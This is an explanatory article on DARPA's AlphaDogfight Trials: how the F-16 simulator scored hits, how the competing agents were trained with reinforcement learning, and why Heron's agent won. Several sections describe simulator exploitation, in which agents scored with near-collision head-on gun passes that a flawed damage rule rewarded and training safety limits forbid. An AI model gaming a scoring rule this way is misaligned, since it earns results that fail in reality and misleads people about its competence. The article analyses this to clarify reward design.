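# AI dogfighting agents trained in simulation: from the AlphaDogfight Trials to flight tests

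## What is a dogfight, and how does a program learn to fly one?

A dogfight is air combat within visual range, in which each aircraft manoeuvres into position to fire on the other. Since 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has funded software that flies dogfights itself. Developers train these programs, called agents, in simulation, over far more fights than a pilot could fly in a lifetime. The best-known agent, from Heron Systems, beat an F-16 instructor pilot 5–0 in a simulator in August 2020, largely with head-on gun attacks. Critics replied that the simulator scored those attacks too generously and that pilots are not even allowed to practise them. The dispute still matters because agents of the same kind have since flown a real jet.

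### Why DARPA chose dogfighting

In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), which introduced the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), DARPA wrote that dogfights "should be rare in the future". The agency wanted pilots to trust software to handle a hard fight, so that they would let it fly while they attended to the wider battle. According to DARPA's programme summary, *ACE*, a person may choose the strategy, targets and weapons, while the software does the manoeuvring.

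A dogfight is a practical test of trust because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the aircraft's physical limits restrict what can happen. It is also where new fighter pilots prove themselves. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed ACE, said in 2019 that the fights would become harder and more realistic only once pilots trusted the software with "bounded, transparent and predictable" behaviour. After the 2020 match, he told DARPA (2020) that the goal had been to earn fighter pilots' respect. ACE also set out to measure trust and calibrate it to what the software can do. A victory that depended on a fault in the simulator would lead pilots to trust the software too much.

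DARPA announced ACE in May 2019. That October, DARPA (2019) picked eight teams for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a related but formally separate contest. The trials began in November 2019 and ended with a final in August 2020. That November, DARPA (2020) described how the ACE teams would build on the trial algorithms. Learned agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The timeline in DARPA's *ACE* shows the demonstrations continuing in 2024.

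### Turning, energy and the control zone

A one-against-one fight often opens with the two aircraft flying towards each other. Pilots call the moment they pass the "merge". Each pilot then turns hard and tries to get behind the other, because a fighter's gun points forward and the aircraft behind can shoot without being shot at. If neither gains enough in the first turn, they merge again. A US Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, compared the best pilots to chess players who think two or three merges ahead. Gaining a few degrees at each merge can suddenly put one aircraft behind the other.

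The position pilots most want in a dogfight is the control zone. Pope, Ide and colleagues, whose Lockheed Martin team finished second in the trials, describe it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) as a rough cone extending back from the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide 2,000 feet back and 40 degrees wide 4,000 feet back. A defender cannot dislodge an attacker who has reached the control zone and flies well. Hitting the target with a gun is also easier from there. The pilot has to match the target's plane of motion, judge the range and aim ahead by the right amount, all at once, and from behind the gap closes slowly enough to allow this.

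Getting there costs energy, which a pilot holds as speed and height and can exchange by climbing or diving. Engineers add the two in one figure, the specific energy:

E = h + v²/2g

Here h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the result is a height. An aircraft at 10,000 feet and 400 knots has a specific energy of about 17,000 feet, because without drag its speed alone would carry it up another 7,000 feet. Hard turning increases drag and can use up energy faster than the engine replaces it. A pilot who always turns as hard as possible may therefore gain some angle now but be slow, low and unable to turn well half a minute later.

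An aircraft can also run out of height. In practice fights, pilots treat a chosen altitude, called the hard deck, as if it were the ground. According to the Navy commander, it is usually 5,000 feet above the real ground, and an aircraft that drops below it loses, which pilots call a "rocks kill". The margin gives a pilot who misjudges a dive room to recover.

### The head-on shot and the rules against it

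A pilot can also shoot before the merge, while the two aircraft are still flying at each other. Pilots call this head-on shot a forward-quarter or high-aspect shot. Two jets flying at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second. The Navy commander estimated that in a normal head-on merge the pilot has around three seconds to use the gun, and must aim, assess, fire and avoid hitting the other aircraft in that time. He considered it a low-probability shot for a human.

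Pilots also hardly ever rehearse it. The US Navy's rules for student pilots, in Naval Air Training Command's *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike* (2016), forbid gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose and require pilots to break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet. The US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) contains nearly the same ban. Pilots must cease a gun attack inside 9,000 feet if the aspect angle exceeds 135 degrees. They measure that angle from the target's tail, so the ban covers the same 45 degrees around the nose. Both services normally require 500 feet between fighters.

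The main reason is the risk of collision. At the closing speed above, the two aircraft cover 500 feet between them in less than four tenths of a second, so a pilot who keeps aiming a moment too long has no time to turn away. In combat, an attacker who destroys an aircraft head-on at close range may also fly into the debris. This danger is absent in practice, where the guns are empty or locked.

These safety rules would not necessarily work in a war. Naval Air Training Command warns students that keeping 500 feet from a real enemy in a head-on pass may put them directly in the line of that enemy's weapons. Human practice fights also don't end with real hits, so instructors score them by convention. In Navy training, one second of accumulated tracking with the gunsight on the target counts as a kill. A simulator also needs a scoring rule to stand in for bullets, and that rule may or may not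 match a real gun well.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more numerical reward becomes more likely. In a simulated dogfight, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers giving the position, speed and orientation of its own aircraft and its opponent's. Its policy, a neural network, converts the list into an action, the settings for the controls and throttle. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward by a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a reward. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, this cycle ran 50 times per simulated second.

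Suppose the agent banks left, brings its nose onto the opponent and scores a hit. Training then adjusts the network to make banking left more likely in similar situations. If the agent banks right and the opponent escapes, it gets no reward. Nobody tells the agent what a turn is for. Its actions are close to random at first, and it develops a policy over a huge number of repetitions, which are possible because the simulator runs much faster than real time. Heron Systems said its agent had trained on at least 4 billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

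The agent has to value later rewards as well as immediate ones, or it would never give up a little now for a better position. Developers therefore train it to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

### Rare rewards, shaping and self-play

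If the agent is rewarded only for hits, it may never receive a reward and so may never learn the task, as Pope and colleagues point out. An opponent in the AlphaDogfight simulator took damage only inside the weapon engagement zone, a cone two degrees wide ahead of the attacker's nose. Even at the right distance, an aircraft pointing in a random direction would have its opponent inside such a cone about once in 13,000 tries, so an untrained agent is far more likely to crash before it scores a hit.

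The program learns little from a lucky hit about the turn that set it up. The Lockheed Martin team used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for its manoeuvring policies, which made 50 decisions per second, so a hit ten seconds in the future is worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of a hit now, or about 0.7 percent.

When the real score comes rarely, the usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. A simple version is a penalty of θ/180 at each step, where θ is the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent. An agent pointing directly away from the opponent loses a full point, one pointing at right angles loses half a point, and one pointing straight at the opponent loses nothing. Even a small turn toward the opponent reduces the penalty immediately, so the agent gets useful feedback long before it scores a hit.

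DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), the Johns Hopkins engineers who built the simulator, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. It can also keep an agent from finding the best solution, because the developer has already written part of the answer into the reward. The choice of reward terms affects tactics. The Lockheed Martin team rewarded one policy for getting behind the opponent's tail, and that policy learned to pursue from there. Two other policies had a positioning reward that ignored which way the opponent was facing, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

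An agent also needs opponents, and fixed, scripted ones soon become too easy. In self-play, it trains against current and earlier versions of itself. The Johns Hopkins engineers kept a store of old versions that were no longer learning. The newest agent fought opponents drawn from this store, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won a large enough share of its fights, a copy of it was added to the store. The opponents therefore improved along with the agent, and their variety made it harder for the agent to succeed by learning one opponent's habits.

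However, all those opponents fly in the same simulator. If a manoeuvre works better there than it would in real flight, both sides can come to rely on it, and self-play cannot reveal the error.

### What counts as simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation is scoring well through something the simulator gets wrong or leaves out, so that the behaviour would lose its value in reality. The simulator here includes the rules for damage and victory as well as the physics of flight. For example, if simulated aircraft could pass through each other unharmed, an agent might learn to fly straight at its opponent and keep firing until the two overlapped. It would win many simulated fights, but the same attack in reality would destroy both aircraft. This requires no intent, because trial and error reinforces any behaviour that scores well. Researchers can test for exploitation by correcting the fault,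 rerunning the fights and checking whether the advantage disappears. However, they have to know about the fault first, and the agent may need retraining before the comparison is fair.

A tactic can look just as strange and still be sound. The Navy commander recalled holding nine times the force of gravity for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then going home for a nap. An agent does not tire, and can hold such a turn for as long as the aircraft's structure and energy allow. Opponents may find that unfair, but the turn would work equally well in a real jet with nobody on board. With a pilot on board, it becomes doubtful if the simulator didn't model the limits of the human body. So whether a tactic is sound can depend on which aircraft the agent is meant to fly. A rule against practising a move doesn't make it unsound, since a shot too dangerous to rehearse might still succeed in combat.

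Some of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and on the real aircraft, comes from small mismatches that the agent never exploited to earn points. The Lockheed Martin team found such a mismatch while still in simulation, when they moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor. Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. These differences compounded 50 times per simulated second and sometimes changed who won the fight. Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but had not confirmed it. The team responded by training every policy with observed values cut to six decimal places and control commands cut to two.

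## What did the AlphaDogfight simulator model and reward?

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the AlphaDogfight simulator for DARPA, and all eight teams competed in it. The simulator combined a detailed model of how an F-16 flies with a very crude model of its gun.

### How the simulated F-16 flew

The physics came from JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates the forces on an aircraft and updates its motion accordingly. The simulated F-16 could move in three directions and rotate about three axes, as a real one does. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021), the other paper by Pope, Ide and colleagues on the Lockheed Martin agent, notes that much of the earlier research on learned dogfighting used simpler physics or had the agent choose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres (15 in one case).

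In the trials, the agent flew the aircraft itself, sending up to 50 commands per simulated second to the stick, rudder and throttle, or up to 15,000 over a full-length fight. Teams could choose a slower rate, and Heron's agent issued about ten commands a second, according to Aviation Week. The commands went to a model of the F-16's flight control system, which then moved the control surfaces. Verdict reported that the virtual F-16 could not make turns or reach g-forces beyond what the real aircraft can handle. But the model was unclassified, so it may not have matched the real jet's performance exactly.

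The laboratory connected JSBSim to the agents through a standard interface for reinforcement learning, so each team could use its own training software. The engineers also built a viewer that drew the flight paths, the weapon engagement zones and each aircraft's remaining health. DeMay and colleagues modelled the viewer on the displays that the Air Force and Navy use to debrief pilots after training flights.

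### What the agents and the pilot could see

Each agent received the exact position, velocity, orientation, rotation rate and health of both aircraft. It also received its own aircraft's accelerations, engine thrust, fuel load and control-surface positions. The simulator added no sensor noise, and an agent could not lose sight of an opponent behind it.

Human pilots have to work hard to get much of this information. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, F-35 instructor pilot Justin Lee says the most difficult part of a dogfight is perceiving what the opponent is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the opponent's lift, which reveal its next move. That direction depends largely on the opponent's roll angle, and the agent received exact values for the roll angle and roll rate.

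For the match against a human, the engineers tried to give the pilot information similar to the agent's through a virtual-reality headset. It showed the distance to the opponent, the closing speed, both health bars and an icon pointing towards the opponent when it was out of view. The pilot's view flashed red when he took damage and blue when he dealt it. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) pointed out that the headset reproduced the agent's perfect information only in part. DeMay and colleagues describe perfect information as unrealistic. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, agreed that perfect information gave his agent a great advantage, but said the aim had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

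### How the simulator scored a hit

No aircraft in the simulator fired anything. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside the weapon engagement zone, which reached from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was:

(3000 − d)/2500

Outside those distances it was zero. Pope and colleagues give each aircraft a starting health of 1.0, so the formula can also be used to calculate how long an attacker with perfect aim needs to destroy an undamaged opponent.

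| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Seconds to destroy an undamaged opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 2,900 | 0.04 | 25.0 |

The simulator required at least 1.25 seconds of tracking at every distance where a Navy student may shoot, longer than the one second that Navy instructors count as a kill.

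The cone was probably 2 degrees wide from edge to edge, so an opponent left it once it was more than 1 degree from where the nose pointed. Pope and colleagues give it a "2 degree aperture", which is the full angle, while Aviation Week describes a 1-degree cone, probably measuring from the center to the edge. Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, told Sandboxx News that his agent won many exchanges when an opponent's nose was "off by that one degree". The Lockheed Martin team's own training reward for hits also used a threshold of 1 degree off the nose. *TempFuser* (2023), a later study of learned dogfighting, describes the zone as a two-degree cone with the same distance limits. Such a cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet and 17 feet across at 500 feet.

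### How a fight ended

An aircraft lost if damage brought its health to zero or if it dropped below the hard deck, the minimum allowed altitude. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The hard deck was 1,000 feet, compared with the 5,000 feet usual in Navy practice. A jet descending at 600 feet per second would hit the ground less than two seconds after crossing the simulator's hard deck.

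The environment also returned a reward, which teams could replace with their own. Pope and colleagues define it as the average, over the 300 seconds, of the damage to the opponent, or zero if the agent is destroyed. This definition is somewhat ambiguous, but if damage accumulates and still counts after a kill, an agent that destroys its opponent after 10 seconds earns about 0.97, and one that takes 150 seconds earns about 0.5. On that reading, the reward strongly favoured quick kills.

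The agent lost no reward for damage to its own aircraft unless the damage was fatal. A win with 1 percent of its health left counted as much as a win with full health, in both the reward and the match result. Pope and colleagues also mention no loss of speed or control as health fell. A nearly destroyed aircraft could apparently fly and shoot as well as an undamaged one, whereas a real jet that had taken so many hits might not get home.

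### What the simulator left out

Fortune (2020) described the simulated gun as "essentially a laser beam". Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target. Suppose the target is 2,000 feet away and crossing at 600 feet per second, and a shell takes half a second to reach it. The pilot must aim 300 feet ahead of the target, more than 8 degrees from its current position. In the simulator, that shot would have done no damage, because the gun instantly hit whatever it was pointed at.

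Leaving out the shells' flight time causes the largest error for shots from the side. When two aircraft fly directly at each other, neither moves much across the other's line of fire, so a pilot barely needs to aim ahead. The omission therefore favoured head-on shots less than it might seem.

The gun had no trigger. Damage built up automatically whenever the opponent was in the cone, so the teams did not have to teach an agent when to fire. Bell told Aviation Week that the data for learning this are "really sparse". Pope and colleagues list fuel, but not ammunition, as something an agent could observe, and their scoring rules do not limit how long an aircraft can shoot. The simulator did not scatter shells randomly, so a steady aim always did the same damage.

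The simulator held both aircraft to an F-16's structural limits but put no physical strain on the human pilot, who sat in a chair on the ground. This probably helped him, because in the last fight he made several turns at nine times the force of gravity, which Sandboxx News noted would have taken a significant toll on him in a real cockpit.

The simulator also did not enforce the training rules on separation and head-on gunshots. Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" these limits. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. The simulator did not model debris either. The fight stopped as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never flew through wreckage.

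### What happened in a collision

The published rules include no penalty for a mid-air collision. Pope and colleagues list three ways a fight could end: damage, the hard deck and the time limit. DeMay and colleagues describe no collision rule either. Two aircraft could probably fly through each other and keep fighting, although neither paper confirms this.

Aircraft did no damage inside 500 feet, so an agent gained no points by coming closer. But an agent that kept aiming at its opponent until they were 500 feet apart in a direct head-on pass was almost certain to come very close to a collision. Two aircraft closing at 1,250 feet per second would meet 0.4 seconds later. In that time, a 9 g turn moves each of them only about 23 feet off its original line, even if the turn starts at full strength. If they turned in opposite directions, their centres would pass about 46 feet apart, which is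 less than the length of an F-16.

Real pilots do collide, even with rules meant to prevent it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports dozens of mid-air collisions involving F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades.

### What a head-on pass was worth

Suppose an agent flies straight at its opponent, closing at a constant v feet per second, and keeps it in the cone all the way from 3,000 to 500 feet. The damage rate rises evenly from 0 to 1 per second over this stretch, so it averages 0.5. The pass lasts 2500/v seconds, which makes the total damage:

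0.5 × 2500/v = 1250/v

At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, or about 370 knots for each aircraft, a single two-second pass would do a total of 1.0 damage, enough to destroy an undamaged opponent. An attacker 2,000 feet behind the opponent would need 2.5 seconds of steady tracking to do the same damage, and would first have to get into that position.

This illustration is idealised, since no agent aims perfectly and the closing speed varies. Fortune reported that the aircraft exceeded 500 miles per hour. If both flew at that speed, they would close at about 1,470 feet per second, and a perfect pass would do 0.85 damage, leaving the opponent with little health for the next pass. Heron's agent did sometimes defeat other agents in a single pass, according to Overt Defense.

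The two seconds available in this example were not unrealistically long, since the Navy commander estimated around three seconds in The War Zone.

Most of the damage comes late in the pass. The first half of the distance, from 3,000 to 1,750 feet, gives only a quarter of the total damage. The last 300 feet, from 800 to 500, take about a quarter of a second and give 23 percent. An agent that turned away early therefore missed a chance to do much more damage. In the final against Heron, Lockheed Martin's agent tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's continued to aim. Pope and colleagues counted 7 percent more shots for their own agent, Lockheed Martin's, but its shots came from farther away and did less damage on average.

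Both aircraft can score during a head-on pass. Each is the same distance from the other, so if both aim accurately, they take damage at the same rate, and two perfect agents would destroy each other at the same moment. Small differences in aim therefore decide the result. If one agent keeps its opponent in the cone for the whole pass and the other does so for 80 percent of it, spread evenly, the first does 1.0 damage, the second does 0.8, and the first wins with a fifth of its health left. Bell explained Heron's wins over Lockheed Martin in much the same way, saying that both agents were doing damage but Heron's kept scoring during the fractions of a second when its opponent's aim slipped.

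An attack from behind is safer but takes time to set up, and a skilled opponent may never allow it. The head-on pass is available almost immediately and favours whichever agent aims even slightly better. Bell told Sandboxx News that his agent would take a 51 percent chance of a kill on the way into an even merge.

### How other rules would change its value

The Air Force's training rule requires pilots to stop direct head-on gun attacks inside 9,000 feet. The simulator awards points only within 3,000 feet, so an agent following that rule could not score on a direct head-on pass. It would have to turn after the merge and gain an angle on its opponent first.

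If the simulator had only enforced the Navy's rule of breaking off at 1,000 feet, a perfect pass at 1,250 feet per second would still have done 0.64 damage. Requiring 500 feet of separation would have reduced the damage far more. If the opponent kept flying straight, an agent turning at 9 g would have had to break off at roughly 2,300 feet to pass 500 feet away, and by then it would have done less than a tenth of the damage of a full pass.

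The effect of a collision penalty depends on how well the agent aims. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and suppose one pass decides the fight. The aircraft collide with probability p, and a collision counts as a loss. If they don't collide, the agent wins with probability q. The average value of the pass is then:

(1 − p)(2q − 1) − p

At Bell's 51 percent, the pass has an expected value of only 0.02 with no risk of collision, and a 2 percent risk makes it negative. An agent that wins 80 percent of its passes would still gain on average unless the risk exceeded 37.5 percent. Counting a collision as one lost fight would discourage evenly matched agents but might not stop one with much better aim. If a collision counted as ten lost fights, even the stronger agent would lose on average once the risk passed about 6 percent.

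## How were the competing agents trained?

The eight teams differed in how much of the job they had their agents learn. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, told Janes that some rivals used expert systems, which follow human-written rules, and others used hybrids with several layers. Heron's agent, Falco, learned the whole job, from handling the controls to choosing tactics. Lockheed Martin's runner-up, PHANG-MAN, had two layers, both trained by reinforcement learning. Pope and colleagues describe PHANG-MAN in detail, including a training mistake that may have hurt it in the final. Heron published far less about Falco, and most of the public information comes from interviews.

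### The laboratory's practice opponents

The Johns Hopkins engineers began giving the teams practice opponents before the first trial and kept updating those opponents. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes in height and speed on a timer. BUD FSM, a stand-in for a novice pilot, detected the state of the fight and gave a scripted response. For example, a scripted agent might slow down sharply when an opponent closed in from behind, so that the opponent overshot.

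The most advanced agent, AlphaMav0, stood in for an expert pilot. It learned by self-play, without human input, against the stored earlier versions described above. The engineers rated the versions with Elo, the chess rating system that estimates relative skill from match results.

DeMay and colleagues had warned that shaped rewards can encourage unintended behaviour, and preferred to handle rare rewards with curriculum learning instead. The agent starts with an easier task, and each time it wins often enough, the software moves the task one step closer to the full fight. A good curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary, but someone has to design the steps. The Lockheed Martin team relied heavily on shaping and asked retired fighter pilots to help write the rewards.

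### How soft actor-critic learns

The team trained PHANG-MAN with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given situation. Training moves the critic's estimate toward the reward received plus its estimate for the next step. It then makes the actor more likely to choose actions with high estimates.

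The critic helps when a good turn leads to a reward only seconds later. Once the critic's estimates are high for positions behind the opponent, the actor gets useful feedback for reaching them, even if it hasn't scored a hit yet.

The word "soft" refers to a bonus for variety. The agent maximises the expected value of this sum over all steps t:

Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αHₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward and γ is the discount factor, as before. Hₜ is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely its choices vary in that situation, and α sets the size of the bonus for that variety. Only the ordinary rewards count when α is zero, and a larger α gives the agent more reason to try different actions. Where one action earns far more than the others, its reward outweighs the bonus and the policy settles on it. Elsewhere the agent keeps experimenting. The algorithm adjusts α automatically during training.

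An untrained dogfighting agent needs this push because hits are rare. If it settled too early on flying level to stay above the hard deck, it might never learn the value of a gun attack.

Soft actor-critic can also learn from old fights. The team ran many copies of the simulator at once, each with a recent copy of the policy, and stored the results in a shared memory of 5 million steps, or about 28 hours of flight at 50 steps per simulated second. A central program drew batches of 256 steps from this memory, favouring the most informative ones, and used them to update the networks.

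### Three policies with different rewards

PHANG-MAN's lower layer contained three policies, and each could fly an entire fight alone. They had the same network design and sent commands 50 times per simulated second, but they differed in their rewards and in the starting positions of their training fights.

The control zone policy learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. Half of its training fights began from random positions, and half began with one aircraft already in the other's weapon engagement zone.

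The aggressive shooter learned to attack from the side and head-on. Its reward for a hit grew as the distance shrank, much as damage did in the simulator. It therefore went for the most damaging shots, even when they exposed it to a counter-attack. In defence, it worked harder to avoid close shots than distant ones.

The conservative shooter earned 3 points for a hit at any scoring distance and lost 3 points when the opponent had the agent in range and in its sights. In the simulator's scoring, a second of tracking at 500 feet does five times as much damage as a second at 2,500 feet. Because its reward ignored that difference, the agent learned to hold any firing position, even a distant one that did little damage, and to evade distant shots as hard as close ones.

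Both shooters always started training episodes with one aircraft in the other's weapon engagement zone, half the time as the attacker and half as the target. This was another way to deal with rare rewards, because a hit was possible from the first moment. The team also biased a quarter of the starts towards low altitude, where an agent could quickly learn to avoid the hard deck.

| Reward term | What it encourages | Policies that used it |
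|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Getting behind the opponent and pointing at it, and avoiding the reverse | Control zone |
| Track angle | Pointing at the opponent, whichever way the opponent faces | Both shooters |
| Closure | Closing the distance when pursuing, and opening it when pursued | Control zone |
| Hits on the opponent | Aiming accurately within gun range | All three |
| Hits by the opponent | Staying out of the opponent's sights | All three |
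| Hard deck | Staying above a minimum altitude | All three |
| Too close | Not overshooting when pursuing | Control zone |

Only the "too close" term concerned the distance between the aircraft. It applied within a limited range of angles and was meant to stop the agent from flying past an opponent it was chasing. Neither shooter's reward included it. The team's rewards therefore didn't discourage near misses in head-on attacks, and the simulator's scoring apparently didn't either.

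### Choosing a policy ten times a second

The upper layer was another neural network, the policy selector. It scored each of the three policies ten times per simulated second, and the highest-scoring policy flew the aircraft until the next choice. The team trained the selector with soft actor-critic too. The selector's reward resembled the simulator's damage formula, with a smaller, steadier reward for pointing towards the opponent.

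The team froze the three policies before training the selector. Otherwise, the selector would have had to keep relearning their behaviour as it changed. The design also let the team replace one policy without retraining the others.

The slower rate made the selector give more weight to later rewards. It used the same discount factor as the lower policies, 0.99, but made 100 decisions in ten seconds instead of 500. If the discount applied once per decision, a hit ten seconds away was worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent of an immediate hit, compared with 0.7 percent for the lower policies. The selector could therefore learn to give up an immediate shot for a better position later, which the lower policies were unlikely to learn without a shaped reward for it.

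In one example fight, PHANG-MAN began with a slight advantage over the conservative shooter, closed in, overshot once, then regained its position and won with sustained hits. The selector's mix of policies depended on the opponent, and was very different against a copy of itself than against Randy, an agent that manoeuvred at random. According to Pope and colleagues, the selector did at least as well against each opponent as the best single policy, and significantly better than any single policy across several opponents.

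### What PHANG-MAN observed and whom it fought

The policies received the position and motion of both aircraft, along with the changes in many of these values over the previous ten steps (about a fifth of a second at 50 steps per second). The lower policies also received details that the selector did not need, such as engine thrust and the positions of the control surfaces.

The simulator provided the health of both aircraft, but the team didn't pass either value to the networks. PHANG-MAN therefore had no direct way to distinguish an undamaged opponent from one that another hit would destroy.

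The team trained it against itself and thirty other opponents, choosing opponents by difficulty based on their performance. Training one of the lower policies took up to a month. The listed training times for several late versions of the whole agent are three to six days, presumably for the selector, since the other components were already frozen.

### How much the agent improved

The team tested successive versions in 100 fights against each of three opponents: the first version of PHANG-MAN, the conservative shooter and the aggressive shooter. The score in the table is wins minus losses over the 300 fights. The team submitted version 9b.

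| Version | What the team changed | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point: a control zone policy at 10 commands per second, plus the conservative shooter | 52 |
| 2 | New control zone policy at 50 commands per second, with the "too close" penalty and one week of training | 56 |
| 3 | Added a network to process recent history; three weeks of training for the new control zone policy; aggressive shooter instead of conservative | 63 |
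| 4 | Version 3 with the conservative shooter | 67 |
| 5 | Version 2 with a second week of training for the control zone policy | 77 |
| 6 | No history network; three weeks for the control zone policy; aggressive shooter; small random changes to the contest's starting positions | 95 |
| 7 | All three policies; new selector reward | 111 |
| 8 | Version 7 with fewer decimal places in the selector's inputs and outputs | 98 |
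| 9a | Fewer decimal places for every policy; five days of training | 116 |
| 9b | Version 9a with a sixth day of training | 134 |
| 10 | Selector rewarded only for hits given and taken; fourth week for the control zone policy | 91 |
| 11b | Version 10's three policies; angle reward and hard-deck penalty restored; new mix of starting positions | 126 |

Version 1 won 157 fights and lost 105, while version 9b won 191 and lost 57, so losses fell by more than wins rose. Version 1 lost five test fights by dropping below the hard deck, but version 9b lost none that way.

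The overall improvement is too large to be luck. If the fights were independent, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of about 20 points, and the rise from 52 to 134 is about four times that. It is much harder to tell which changes were responsible, because only a few comparisons alter a single thing, and chance could explain any of their effects. Swapping the aggressive shooter for the conservative one raised the score by 4 points, a second week of training for the control zone policy raised it by 21, and cutting the selector's decimal places lowered it by 13.

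The larger steps between versions combined several changes. Version 6 scored 32 points more than version 3, but the team had dropped the history network and varied the starting positions. Version 7 introduced a new reward and a third policy. Even the small step from version 1 to version 2 combined a faster control rate, a new penalty and a newly trained policy.

For version 10, the team removed the selector's intermediate rewards and left only those for hits, and the agent's score fell to 91. The control zone policy had also received another week of training, so the comparison with 9b doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. However, version 11b used the same three policies as version 10, and its score recovered to 126 after the team restored the other rewards and changed the starting positions. This is moderate evidence that reward shaping helped the selector, despite its risks.

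The test opponents also limit what the scores can show. Of the 82 points gained, 73 came from fights against the two shooters, which were components of the submitted agent. Against version 1, the score rose only from 40 to 49.

Version 1 beat a copy of itself by 58 wins to 18, although the two should have won about equally often. Chance would produce such a lopsided result less than once in 100,000 tests. Perhaps the starting positions favoured the agent under test, or the copy flew with some added randomness, but Pope and colleagues give no reason. If the agent under test had the same advantage in every test, version 1 would be weaker than both shooters, despite its narrow leads over them. The scores are therefore better for comparing versions with one another than for judging whether any version was better than its opponents.

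### The tenfold health mistake

During training, the team gave each aircraft ten times its normal health. Fights lasted longer, so each one provided richer data about attack and defence. But the extra health also changed which tactics were worth using.

In the contest, a perfect head-on pass at a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second could destroy an undamaged opponent. In training, the opponent had ten times as much health, so the same pass removed only a tenth of it. An agent therefore had much more to gain from a position behind the opponent, where it could keep scoring for many seconds. An agent that broke off the pass at 800 feet instead of continuing to 500 gave up damage worth 2.3 percent of the opponent's health in training, but 23 percent in the contest.

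PHANG-MAN tended to break off inside 800 feet in the final, which it lost to Falco. Pope and colleagues suspect that training with inflated health led it to favor a good position for the next exchange over immediate damage. When it survived the first exchange, it usually reached a strong position, but in most fights it didn't survive that long. Falco often won with very little health left.

The missing health values probably made this worse. Suppose the opponent has 5 percent of its health left and is 800 feet away, in PHANG-MAN's sights. The simulator's formula gives 0.88 damage per second at that distance, so PHANG-MAN would destroy the opponent by keeping it there for about 0.06 seconds, or three control steps. If PHANG-MAN breaks off instead, it gives up a fight it has almost won. But it received the same inputs as against an undamaged opponent, so it could not learn to treat the two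 cases differently. The team also gave no reward for finishing an opponent off. In their journal paper, Pope and colleagues conclude that they had inadvertently trained the agent to give away near victories.

This explanation fits what happened in the fights, but the team did not report retraining the agent with normal health to test it. The conservative shooter's reward may also have contributed, because it was the same for a hit at 2,500 feet as for one at 600 feet, which gave the agent no incentive to move closer.

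PHANG-MAN learned tactics suited to its training fights, and they became less useful when the rules changed, even though the contest used the same simulated aircraft and gun. This mistake is almost the reverse of simulator exploitation. Pope and colleagues argue that an agent with PHANG-MAN's mix of aggressive and conservative tactics could still make a trustworthy wingman outside the contest, where self-preservation matters most and head-on attacks are not feasible.

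### How Heron trained Falco

Heron also started with soft actor-critic, but its agents stopped improving. Darcey told Overt Defense that the company switched to proximal policy optimisation in February or March 2020. This algorithm learns from fresh fights flown with the current policy and limits how far each update can change that policy. Darcey blamed soft actor-critic for the plateau, although PHANG-MAN came second using it. Heron also restarted training with everything it had learned about what worked, so the change of algorithm may not account for the whole improvement.

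The pandemic delayed the final from April to August, which gave the teams more time to train. Darcey said Heron had been well ahead in April, but other teams caught up when Heron's progress stalled again. His team pulled away again only near the end, and he was not sure it would have won a final held in June or July.

Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. According to Aviation Week, these agents had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Darcey compared the league to the one used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said the league's variety prepared Falco for any opponent, including a human. However, every agent in the league flew in the same simulator.

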